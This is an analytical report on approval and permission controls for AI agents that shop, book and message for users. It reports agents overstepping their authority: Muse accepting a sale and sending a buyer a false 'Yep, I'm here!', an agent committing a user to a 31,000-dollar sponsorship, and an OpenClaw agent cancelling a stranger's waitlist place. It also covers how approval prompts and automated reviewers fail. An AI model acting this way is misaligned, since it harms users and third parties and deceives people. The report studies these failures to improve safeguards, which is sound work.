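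OpenAI describes a firmer rule for Dots. ChatGPT Wallet "requires a security check for every purchase", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* explains that users can review the items and total cost and approve the purchase with Face ID or a fingerprint. Operator relied on its model to ask for approval, whereas Wallet makes the check part of the payment, so a model that didn't ask should be unable to pay.

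This protection applies to purchases made through Wallet. A dot that signs in to a grocery site with a card already on file, as Operator did, might be able to pay without Wallet. Users may have reasons to pay that way. Shops' fraud filters can still block Wallet payments, according to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). Wallet also works only in the United States so far, although OpenAI extended dots to more users in Europe on 2 December 2026, according to Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*.

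Outside Wallet, users depend on the more general controls listed in OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), including rules for when a dot may act, custom rules that users can set, and a separate check before it acts. If the check catches unwanted orders that the acting model misses, it improves on a rule that only that model enforces.

PYMNTS reported that, with the December expansion, OpenAI said dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. Many users would welcome fewer questions, and Fowler called Operator's constant pauses for information one of its biggest limitations. But a dot then has to judge correctly what the user has already permitted, and Operator may have misjudged this when it ordered the eggs. OpenAI evidently still finds this difficult. In September 2026, one of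 its safety executives said the company was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen slightly short of its standard for keeping to the task and to what the user had allowed, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also plans to let users approve Wallet purchases in advance, within spending limits or for specific products. A spending limit alone would do little to prevent an order like Fowler's. If a user had approved $35 for groceries, the $31.43 egg order would go through without the assistant asking first.

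## Approval steps that failed to stop a purchase or a deal

An approval step needs a list of the types of action that require the user's agreement and a way to detect when the assistant is about to take one. It must then describe the action to the user and block it until the user answers. If any of these parts fails, an unwanted purchase can go through, even if the assistant asks for approval many times a day.

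### From the list to the block

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives a typical list of actions that need approval, which includes sending a message, deleting a file, changing account settings, sharing sensitive information, and making a purchase or other financial transaction. OpenAI includes these actions because they can affect another service, expose private information or be hard to undo. Such a list fails when it leaves out an action or describes one so narrowly that the assistant can get the same result in a way the list doesn't cover.

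The detector can be the assistant's own model, instructed to ask the user for approval. Operator worked this way when it ordered eggs without requesting the required confirmation. Muse has a separate agent, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet, according to Meta (2026). Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Even a separate detector can make mistakes, especially when it must infer what the user wanted.

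Users can judge an action only by what the approval prompt shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A shopping prompt that left out the total or the delivery address would have the same weakness.

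An approval step has to block unapproved actions whatever the model does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in a conversation, and no software enforced it. A payment system can enforce approval by rejecting any payment that lacks cryptographic proof of the user's consent.

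A refusal can also cover less than the user expects. In a hands-on test for Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026), the reviewer denied Muse access to a website. The denial applied only to that request, and the article warns that Muse may then suggest another way to reach the same page. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. A Deny button doesn't show whether a shopper who declines a bikini wants a cheaper one or none at all.

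An approval step stops an unwanted action only if every part of the step works, so even small failure rates compound. If each of four parts works nine times in ten, given that the earlier parts have worked, the step lets through 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of unwanted actions.

### Store credit and a dinner reservation

Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, had been using Instinct for about a month to shop, order Ubers and book flights when it bought her a bikini. She had returned a swimsuit and asked for alternatives from the same site, and Instinct sent her a link to approve its choice. She told The Wall Street Journal, in an October 2026 article that Mint also published, that she never approved it but got an email confirming the purchase. She couldn't cancel the order and hoped to return the bikini.

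Benning says that Instinct sends an approval link for anything involving a credit card, and that this order bypassed the link because it used store credit. The article contains no response from Instinct, so this is one customer's inference from one purchase, but it fits the facts. If the link works by releasing a card for payment, an order that store credit covers in full doesn't need it. Shops often apply a credit balance automatically at checkout, so Instinct may have started what looked like a card purchase and then reached a page with nothing left to pay.

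If Benning is right, the list was too short because it covered one way of paying and omitted another. But she received a prompt, and the order went ahead without her answer, so the block failed too. A rule that applied to placing any order would have covered store credit, gift cards and airline miles as well as cards. OpenAI's phrase about purchases and other financial transactions is closer to such a rule.

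Even that rule might have missed the other thing Instinct did for Benning without her approval. She had asked it to handle her dinner reservations while she was travelling in New York. It told her it had booked a table on a night when she had other plans, which it had information about. Instinct had paid nothing, but the restaurant charged a no-show fee of $50 a head, so the booking could have cost her money. She had Instinct cancel the table and ask the restaurant to waive the fee, and the restaurant agreed.

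Benning had asked for reservations, so the type of action was fine and only the evening was wrong. A list of action types can't catch this mistake because it treats all bookings the same. Instinct would have had to either ask about every table or compare each booking with her plans and ask only when they clashed. The second option would interrupt her far less, and Instinct already had the information.

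Benning's impression is that Instinct functions perfectly 90% of the time. If that is roughly right, someone who gives an assistant ten errands a week will have to correct about one of them. Correcting a mistake is easier if the assistant asks first. Benning could have rejected the bikini with one tap before the order, but afterwards she could only hope to return it.

### What "always allow" covered

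Once a user grants a standing permission, the assistant stops asking before later actions of that kind. According to a Meta help page quoted by Starry Hope, Muse's approval cards can let the user allow an action once, for the current task, for a particular website, or always for a connected app, though each card shows only some of these choices. Narrower permissions can also cover many sites. In Starry Hope's test, one card asked for web access "starting with" a single site, and one tap on Allow covered every site that Muse visited for the task.

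In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, chose "always allow" when he let Muse, Meta's AI agent, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Within a day, Muse had accepted a stranger's offer for a keyboard and given out Robb's address, and the buyer had come to his house late at night to collect it. When the buyer arrived, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, according to *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Robb didn't know about the visit until afterwards.

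SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* adds that the buyer sent a photo of the entrance, waited, left without the keyboard and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name for the delay, and only then told Robb what had happened. The two men later resolved the matter, and the buyer came back and bought something else.

Robb posted screenshots of the conversations, so there is little doubt about what Muse wrote. The keyboard's price is less clear. Robb's first post complained of a "lowball price", and a later article in Mint reports that Muse accepted $600. The AP story, which draws on an interview with Robb and a response from Meta, gives no price for the keyboard. It does report that Muse seemed to suggest to a buyer of another item that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that this was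 an error and didn't comment further.

It took longer to establish whether Muse had exceeded its permissions in the keyboard sale. David Singleton of Meta replied to Robb publicly before the company had finished investigating. He said that Meta's reviews of similar reports had consistently found Muse following direct instructions and correctly asking for permission, according to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026). Sood sensibly left open whether Muse had done so this time.

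Robb then reviewed the records with Meta's team. SMARTmania reports that he had allowed Muse to send automatic messages to interested buyers, using a template that contained the pickup address he had entered. Muse had offered him one-time or permanent permission, and he had chosen permanent. He still expected it to check with him before it accepted a particular offer. Meta said it had found no breach of its privacy controls. Robb says the company promised to explain the permission more clearly, and Mint attributes a similar promise about the prompt to Meta itself.

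Meta seems to be right that Muse had permission to send the messages, but Robb's expectation was reasonable too. People on Marketplace use messages to accept offers, give out an address, set a time and say whether they are at home. Permission to send messages therefore included the power to make a deal, though this isn't obvious from the word "messages". The granted authority covered every reply Muse could write, while Robb's intended authority probably covered only answers to questions such as whether the keyboard was still for sale. "Yep, I'm here!" is a separate problem because it was false, and would have been a bad reply whatever Muse had permission to send.

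Muse's rule for purchases didn't protect Robb, because he was selling. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026), published about two months later, states that purchases need approval every time. For other tasks, users can choose whether Muse may proceed without asking, and for how long. Treating sales and purchases differently is odd, because an agreed sale can commit a user as much as a purchase at the same price. A time limit alone wouldn't have helped Robb much, because the buyer came within a day and a week-long permission would have covered the visit.

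A standing permission can also exclude certain actions. OpenAI doesn't offer "always allow" for app actions that require additional safety review. In Anthropic's browser extension, a user who always allows actions on a site still has to approve some of them individually, including entering potentially sensitive information, which could well include a home address, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The same guide prohibits purchases in every mode, so a careless approval shouldn't lead to one, but the extension can't finish a shopping errand. These exclusions still depend on a detector recognising sensitive information within an ordinary action, such as an address in the middle of a chat message.

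Robb first told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him, and later disconnected it from most of his apps. Disconnecting it is more reliable than instructing it, since Muse had already failed to keep to his minimum price. Robb also proposed labelling Muse's automatic replies "Sent By Muse". With the label, the buyer would have known that the assurance at the door came from software, but Robb would still have had an unexpected visitor.

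Programmers, who have used agents for longer than most people, often give them broad standing permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of its coding agent had at some point turned off approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. About half of the active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything, including deleting files or sending data elsewhere. The mistake resembles Robb's, since "Python" and "messages" both sound narrower than they are.

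### How often people say yes

Some people give standing permissions because they are tired of answering prompts. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Automatic approval was involved in 80 of them, and some users had turned it on because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

Users who keep approval prompts on accept nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 the company's figure was 97%. These figures don't prove carelessness, because if only one request in a hundred is bad, a perfectly attentive user will still approve 99% of them. Judging whether users are paying attention requires knowing which requests they should have refused.

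Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission prompt, using 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

There are reasons to expect shoppers to do better than the testers, who worked in a special environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Recognising a dangerous command also takes some knowledge, while nearly anyone can see that they are about to buy a bikini. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the case for a feature that replaces the prompts. These points don't explain why refusals were rarer late in a session. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and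 the 5% come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

If a shopper's own refusal rate did fall from 17% to 5% as the prompts mounted up, asking more often could easily backfire. Each unwanted action would be 3.4 times less likely to be refused, so the extra prompts would have to raise the number of unwanted actions shown to the user at least 3.4-fold to stop as many as before. Prompts about opening a website or filling a basket are unlikely to do that, since few of those actions are unwanted.

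Better detection of when to ask for approval doesn't help much if users don't read the requests. If an assistant asked in 92% of the cases where it should, as Operator did, and users stopped 13.6% of the unwanted actions they were asked to approve, as Anthropic's testers did, the approval step would stop about 12.5% of unwanted actions (0.92 × 0.136). Asking every time it should would raise that only to 13.6%.

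In Yan's experiment, which is closer to household errands, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, a second group had a model review the actions, and the rest began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

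The people who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. Based on Yan's numbers, they stopped about 40%, compared with about 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually approved. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

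Fatigue doesn't easily explain this result. The rule-writers answered about 11 prompts each, compared with 18 for those who judged every action, yet they let more through. Even 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why the rules did worse. It does suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough to make people read them.

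Some participants may also have approved an extra action because they liked it, in which case a purchase they hadn't asked for no longer counts as unauthorised. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as stable preferences. For example, an assistant might stop asking about groceries after twenty quick approvals when the user was only busy.

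### When a question is worth the interruption

An assistant that always checks with its user may save them no time. A writer for the travel magazine Afar asked Google's Gemini agent to find a nonstop flight from the Washington area to Cancún. The agent took 21 minutes to find one for $767, stopped to ask for the traveller's details, filled them in slowly, and stopped again to ask whether to proceed. The writer found this slower and harder than booking by hand.

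Gemini spent 21 minutes clicking through search pages before it asked for anything, so its questions weren't the main cause of the delay. Muse also asked whether the writer was ready to book, but it found a fare $138 lower in three minutes. Afar makes the broader point that an agent that has to stop for information or permission usually can't finish a job in the background. Even a question that takes seconds to answer can hold up the assistant until morning if it arrives while the user is asleep, and the fare may be gone by then.

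Asking the user for approval is worthwhile when q × r × D is greater than c, where q is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, r is the chance that the user notices and refuses, D is the damage if the action goes ahead, and c is the cost of the interruption. If q is 5%, r is 50% and an interruption takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time, asking about a non-refundable $600 flight saves $15 on average, so the assistant should ask. Asking about a $6 carton of eggs saves an average of 15 cents, which is less than the interruption costs.

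These numbers are invented, and r will fall below 50% if the assistant asks too often, because each question about eggs makes the user a little less likely to read the one about the flight. Meta appears to have designed Muse with this in mind. Its executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve reflexively. Muse therefore requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk ones proceed once the user has authorised them. But one type of action can include both sensitive and low-risk cases. Most of the messages Robb allowed were probably harmless, but a few brought a stranger to his door.

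An automated reviewer avoids fatigue. Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts in its coding agent with a second model that checks actions before they run, and since October 2026 the company has been making it the default in most of its Claude apps. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers had seen, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. Adding the testers' refusals would have caught only six more commands out of 1,053.

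The reviewer involves the same trade-off between interruptions and errors. Anthropic describes an earlier version in which a fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower check of the actions it flagged reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. Anthropic says that switching to the reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

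In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook a vague request, or one earlier approval, for the user's consent to something much more drastic. A shopping assistant could make the same mistake by treating approval of last week's grocery order as approval of this week's.

A reviewer would probably not do as well with shopping as it did with code. A command that deletes a company's database is dangerous almost regardless of who runs it, but to recognise an unwanted purchase, such as a bikini, the reviewer has to know what the user wanted. In Yan's experiment with everyday tasks, the model blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions than the people who judged each one, though the difference could be due to chance.

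Asking fewer, larger questions might work better. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must come from users rejecting plans to improve them, but those users are evidently reading the plans. Robb would probably have paused at a plan that read "I'll accept offers above your minimum and send buyers your address". Salerno and colleagues also cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end.

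A plan can't settle every later decision, because the assistant doesn't yet know which buyer will write or what a shop will charge, but the user can reserve certain decisions. Kai, an engineer Anthropic interviewed for *Running auto mode in production*, doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time" and uses auto mode for all his own coding. But he approves actions by hand when the agent reviews other people's work on his behalf. For household errands, a similar rule would let the assistant search and compare freely but make it ask before committing the user to anyone else, even for a restaurant booking that requires no advance payment.

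## Bookings and agreements made without charging a card

An assistant can cost its user money without paying for anything. A restaurant may take a booking for free and charge a fee if nobody turns up, and a company may accept a promise by email and send the invoice later. One-time card numbers, spending limits and payment approvals don't stop the assistant from making these commitments, because it isn't paying yet. By the time someone asks for money, the user either owes it or has to explain why they won't pay.

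Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who faced a $200 charge after Instinct booked a restaurant table without his authorisation. The article relies on a post on X and calls the charge a cancellation fee in one place and a no-show fee in another, so it is weak evidence for the details. But such fees are common, and Annica Benning might have paid one for her unwanted dinner reservation if the restaurant hadn't waived it.

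### A sponsorship agreed overnight

Before going to bed one evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. The agent ran on Tasklet, an automation service from the software company Shortwave.

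The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the agent spent the night searching for people connected with the event, texting them and trying to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people Heyneman wanted to meet. After a long conversation with a businessman in Switzerland, it succeeded. But it had also agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship, against Heyneman's original instructions.

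Heyneman couldn't pay. When he told the organisers, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) to attend. It isn't clear how much of this cost the agent caused, since he wanted to go to Davos anyway and might have had to pay something to get in.

CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* gives the price as $30,000 and describes it as the fee for a speaking slot. CBS took the story from the Times, so the Times' figure and its description of the deal as a sponsorship are more reliable.

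Neither outlet quotes Heyneman's instructions or the agent's messages, so it is hard to tell why the agent agreed. Andrew Lee, who runs Shortwave, told CBS that such problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions. Lee has an interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. For example, "get me a speaking slot" and "don't spend much" conflict if the only slots left are for sponsors. A human assistant would probably report the price and wait for an answer.

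An approval step for payments wouldn't have prevented the agreement. If Heyneman had connected a card and required his approval for every charge, the agent could still have sent the same messages, and he would have been asked for approval only when the invoice arrived, if at all. He in effect refused the payment when he told the organisers that he couldn't afford it, but this didn't undo the agreement, and it put his attendance at risk.

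### An email account has no credit limit

An email service handles a message that suggests coffee the same way as one that accepts a 24,000-franc sponsorship. It checks that the sender has access to the account, and it may check for spam, but it doesn't check what the sender is promising. An assistant with permission to send messages can therefore make any promise that somebody else will accept. The same is true of text messages, phone calls and marketplace chats, as Matt Robb discovered when Muse agreed to a sale for him.

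This weakens the earlier upper limit on an errand's expected loss, p × L. In the grocery example, L, the largest possible loss, was $4,025. Heyneman's agent promised nearly eight times that amount, and neither account of the case mentions a card. A messaging credential has no balance or credit limit to cap L.

When no card is charged, it is usually the other party who limits the loss. They may ask for a deposit, check whether the sender has the authority to agree, or release the user from a promise they can't keep. Heyneman paid only about 15% of what the agent had promised. But users don't control these limits and can't count on them.

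Instinct's terms of service explicitly authorised the software to enter into binding agreements or transactions in the user's name, according to Libero's *L'assistente AI Instinct e i rischi strutturali per la privacy degli utenti*, an Italian article about its early test phase. Whether an agreement like Heyneman's would legally bind the user is a separate question.

Kyle Wild, a software engineer in California who lets agents text friends, colleagues and restaurants, told the Times that anyone who has had human employees knows they make mistakes too. The comparison is fair for a text about dinner, but most companies wouldn't let a new employee sign a $31,000 sponsorship deal, and someone negotiating with that employee could ask what they were allowed to agree to. It isn't clear whether the Swiss businessman knew he was dealing with software.

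### Letting the assistant draft but not send

In The Star, Lee advises letting an agent draft any number of emails but preventing it from sending them until the user has checked them. A draft commits nobody to anything, and the user can delete it. The user also sees the exact words that would go out, so they don't have to rely on the assistant's summary.

The drawback is that the agent can no longer negotiate while its user is asleep. Heyneman would have woken to a few unsent text messages and no speaking slot. He would then have had to approve every message in a long conversation, and could easily have missed a sentence accepting a sponsorship in an otherwise friendly email.

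A compromise would be to let the agent send messages that don't commit the user to anything, but make it stop before accepting a price or promising anything. This would have let Heyneman's agent find out the cost overnight and leave the decision to him. But the software would have to recognise commitments in ordinary language, and a sentence like "we'd be delighted to go ahead on those terms" makes one without mentioning a sum, date or product.

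The agent could also tell people at the start that nothing is agreed until the user confirms it personally. This doesn't depend on detecting commitments, and it gives the other side a reason to wait before relying on a promise. It wouldn't help with an automated booking form, which generally can't act on such a warning.

Some products now let users skip the check that Lee recommends. If the user enables it, Anthropic's assistant Claude can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without approval, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary from August. The summary mentions no incidents with the feature.

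That same month, Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her first. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), which is based on a single TechCrunch article, describes the email as innocuous. Stanton said the incident broke her trust, and she disconnected her email from Instinct. Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, later said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

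Stanton's reaction seems reasonable even though the email did no harm. Instinct may have correctly judged this message safe to send, or it might have sent anything it wrote. One harmless email doesn't show which, and she could have found out only by letting it send more.

Messages can also cause trouble without committing the user to anything. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, was using OpenClaw to email himself a daily news digest when he gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. It sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). A limit of, say, ten messages an hour would have stopped most of these, whereas a check for commitments might have let them all through.

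### A stranger's place on a gym waiting list

Heyneman and Stanton had chosen to use an assistant and bore most of the consequences themselves. In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported a case in which a stranger who had nothing to do with the assistant lost out.

The user was Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products to other businesses. He had set up an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to book popular classes at his gym. ABC used only his first name, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026) gives his full name and dates the incident to 30 April.

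In the Indian Express's retelling of ABC's report, Bird asked the agent to book a morning class, and within minutes it reported that it could book him into classes several weeks ahead, much earlier than the gym allowed. Other accounts give the period as months and state that the agent made the bookings, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that it only offered Bird the option.

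Bird was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It cancelled the first person's place and told Bird that he was now third. It described the cancellation as a test. When Bird told it to undo this, it replied that it couldn't. According to Tom's Hardware, it apologised and explained that the person would have to rejoin the list. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* points out that this would put them behind everyone already waiting, including Bird.

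Bird had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tried to find out by doing it. It could have answered, without taking any action, that he would move up only if other people dropped out. The "test" still left two people ahead of him. Direct Message News relays a similar complaint about Instinct, also from a post on X, that it cancelled a user's flight when asked to look up the cancellation terms.

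Nearly all the evidence for the gym case comes from Bird, so it is thinner than the amount of coverage suggests. He wrote in his first account, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, that the agent *could* cancel other members' reservations, not that it had done so. The stranger who lost a place appears only in ABC's later report. ABC quoted messages in which the agent described the cancellation, but agents can be wrong about their own actions, and nobody has published a record from the booking system.

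Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026). The article also says that some stories about rogue agents feel like marketing stunts. Bird's job makes that suspicion somewhat more plausible, and he has reportedly since taken down his own account. None of this shows that he made the story up, and an agent that could make the cancellation might well have tried it. But neither the gym nor the stranger has independently confirmed the story.

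### When the user has no right to approve

In the earlier cases, the assistant used authority that its user had. Fowler was entitled to buy eggs, and Heyneman could have agreed to a sponsorship himself. Bird, however, had no right to cancel another member's place. His agent could do it because the booking service failed to check permissions.

The earlier model was based on the assumption that a service enforces its own rules. If R is the set of actions those rules allow the account holder, an ordinary login grants authority, G, roughly equal to R. At the gym, G was larger than R, and the difference, G − R, included the early bookings and the cancellation, which would have been wrong even if Bird had wanted them.

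An approval step gives only limited protection here. Users can consent to spending their own money, but their consent doesn't make it acceptable to take something from someone else. Bird's alarm suggests that he would have refused if the agent had asked before removing someone, but another user might have agreed, and the stranger would still have lost their place.

A narrower credential might not have helped either. Limiting a credential to the user's own bookings works only if the service checks whose booking the agent is trying to change, so the gym's software provider had to fix the problem. *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security* (Gupta, 2026) argues that many small firms have the same gap, so other businesses may need to fix it too.

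The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), which advises the public on cyber security, responded to ABC's report the day after it appeared. It cites the case as an example of the risk of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a loophole that technically achieves a goal but conflicts with the user's intent. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoiding giving them broad access, and having a person review and approve their actions, particularly those that may involve other users.

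The advice about low-risk tasks wouldn't have helped Bird much, because booking a gym class is a very low-risk task. Engadget asks whether he was supposed to tell the agent not to hack anything or remove anyone from a waiting list. A general instruction never to change another customer's booking would be short enough to include every time, but it would work only if the agent followed it. The advice about other users is more useful, because it depends on who could be affected rather than on how harmless the task sounds.

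Even the early bookings might have harmed other people. Places in popular classes are limited, so any place that Bird held months ahead would have been unavailable to members who waited for booking to open, and they would have had no way of knowing why.

### Who lost out, and what anyone could undo

The buyer in Robb's keyboard sale also lost time. The buyer drove 30 minutes to Robb's home, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*. The buyer then waited from about 9:15 to 9:38 p.m., and Muse's false message at 9:27 may account for the last 11 minutes. Screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* show a listed price of only CA$15, so the $600 in one later report looks like a mistake.

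The table compares these cases by who bore the cost and what anyone could still do about it.

| What the assistant did | Who bore the cost | What anyone could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to a sponsorship for Heyneman | Heyneman, and perhaps organisers who expected the money | The organisers could release him from the deal |
| Booked gym classes too early, if it did | Other members who wanted those places | Bird could cancel the bookings |
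| Removed a stranger from the waiting list | The stranger | The gym could perhaps restore the place before the class |
| Sent an email for Stanton | Mainly Stanton, who lost trust in Instinct | Nothing, once the recipient had read it |
| Sent hundreds of messages for Boyd | Boyd, his wife and his contacts | Nothing, though he could apologise |
| Arranged a pickup for Robb | The buyer, who lost an evening, and Robb, who got a negative rating | They could arrange another sale, but the buyer couldn't get his time back |

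A larger loss is not always harder to undo. Heyneman's agreement involved by far the most money, but the organisers could still have released him from it. The email that Instinct sent for Stanton cost nothing, but nobody could take it back. Gmail lets users cancel a message for at most 30 seconds after sending it, which is little help if they don't know the assistant has sent one.

An action may also be called "irreversible" only because the assistant can't undo it, even if someone else could. Bird's agent couldn't restore the stranger's place, but the gym's staff might have been able to, since the class was still some days away. Bird had the agent draft an email to the software provider about the security problem, but no published account mentions anyone asking the gym to restore the stranger's place.

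The stranger would first have had to notice the cancellation. Fowler's card company told him about the eggs within minutes, and Heyneman found out about the sponsorship the next morning. But people on a waiting list don't get an alert when someone else's assistant cancels their place, and IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone told this person why theirs had disappeared. Bird learned of the cancellation only because the agent told him. If the agent had reported only that he was now third, he would have had no reason to complain.

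## How often assistants exceed what they were asked to do

Nobody knows how often AI assistants buy or book things that their users didn't ask for. Public databases contain few such cases, and those few are unrepresentative. Controlled tests give more reliable figures. In one test published in October 2026, agents did something the user hadn't authorised in about a fifth of 6,864 runs. But the researchers had built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the rate is probably lower for ordinary errands.

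### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database's page *AI agent system users* covers eleven incidents up to November 2026, none of them a purchase. In five, an agent deleted or tried to delete files, databases or emails. Two involve exposed credentials, and the other four involve the gym waiting list, Robb's home address, Stanton's email and Vo's old messages.

Anyone can submit a public account of an incident to the database, and its editors group accounts of the same event under one number. The egg order has an entry, but it isn't on this page, so even a count within the database depends on how the editors label the people involved.

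In one of the eleven entries, Claude Code saved credentials inside commands that users approved for reuse, and some users then published the settings files containing them. Researchers reportedly found 31,088 distinct secrets in public code repositories, 5,343 of which still worked. They could count the secrets because the files were public. A proper count of unwanted orders would require card statements and shop accounts, which outsiders can't search.

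The OECD's monitor gathers news articles about AI, and a model writes both the summary and the reason for calling an event an incident. The summary for one entry, *AI Agents Cause Unauthorized Actions and Security Risks in Enterprises*, says that agents such as OpenClaw deleted data and made unauthorised purchases, and that such incidents have occurred in Taiwan. It gives no buyer, shop or amount, so it could describe one purchase or many, or repeat a story that appears elsewhere. The monitor's summary of Zscaler's research also mentioned financial losses that Zscaler hadn't reported, so a summary alone is weak evidence that a purchase happened.

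*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had listed 44 cases by June 2026 in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five of the cases involve both overreach and deception.

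The word "knowingly" excludes much of what a shopper would worry about. Operator may have misread the request for eggs, and a misreading isn't a knowing breach, whatever it costs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is also unlikely to include unwanted grocery orders, because its examples of overreach are technical, such as breaking out of a sealed test environment, getting around safeguards, or using resources the agent wasn't meant to have.

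The collection is also selective. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests. METR found more than 100 solutions there that it considered cheating and kept the most interesting. Another 21 cases come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. Three come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may mean only that it publishes more about its models' mistakes.

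The security company Enkrypt AI runs a registry with stricter rules about harm. According to its *Agent Incident*, every record needs a source that the company has retrieved, and a researcher's demonstration never counts as harm. Guardio's fake Walmart and Zscaler's sandbox payments would therefore be recorded but not counted as losses. This distinction is sensible, although a sourced report can still be false.

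### Two stories without a source

Two stories often come up in discussions of assistants and money. In one, an OpenClaw agent bought $8,000 worth of courses. In the other, an agent acting as a "life optimiser" went on a $3,000 spree. Neither has a traceable source, so it isn't possible to confirm the amounts, the buyers, or even that anyone was charged.

Both stories are technically plausible. An agent in a logged-in browser with a saved card can buy a course as easily as a carton of eggs, and "optimise my life" is vague enough to cover almost any purchase. But plausibility doesn't show that either story is true, because an invented or exaggerated one would need to be plausible too. Ten articles that copy the same post count as only one piece of evidence.

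A card statement, a receipt or a named buyer would do much to settle the matter. Fowler's eggs cost a tiny fraction of either sum, but his case is far better evidence because he had the itemised charges and OpenAI admitted a mistake.

### The $6,531 cloud bill

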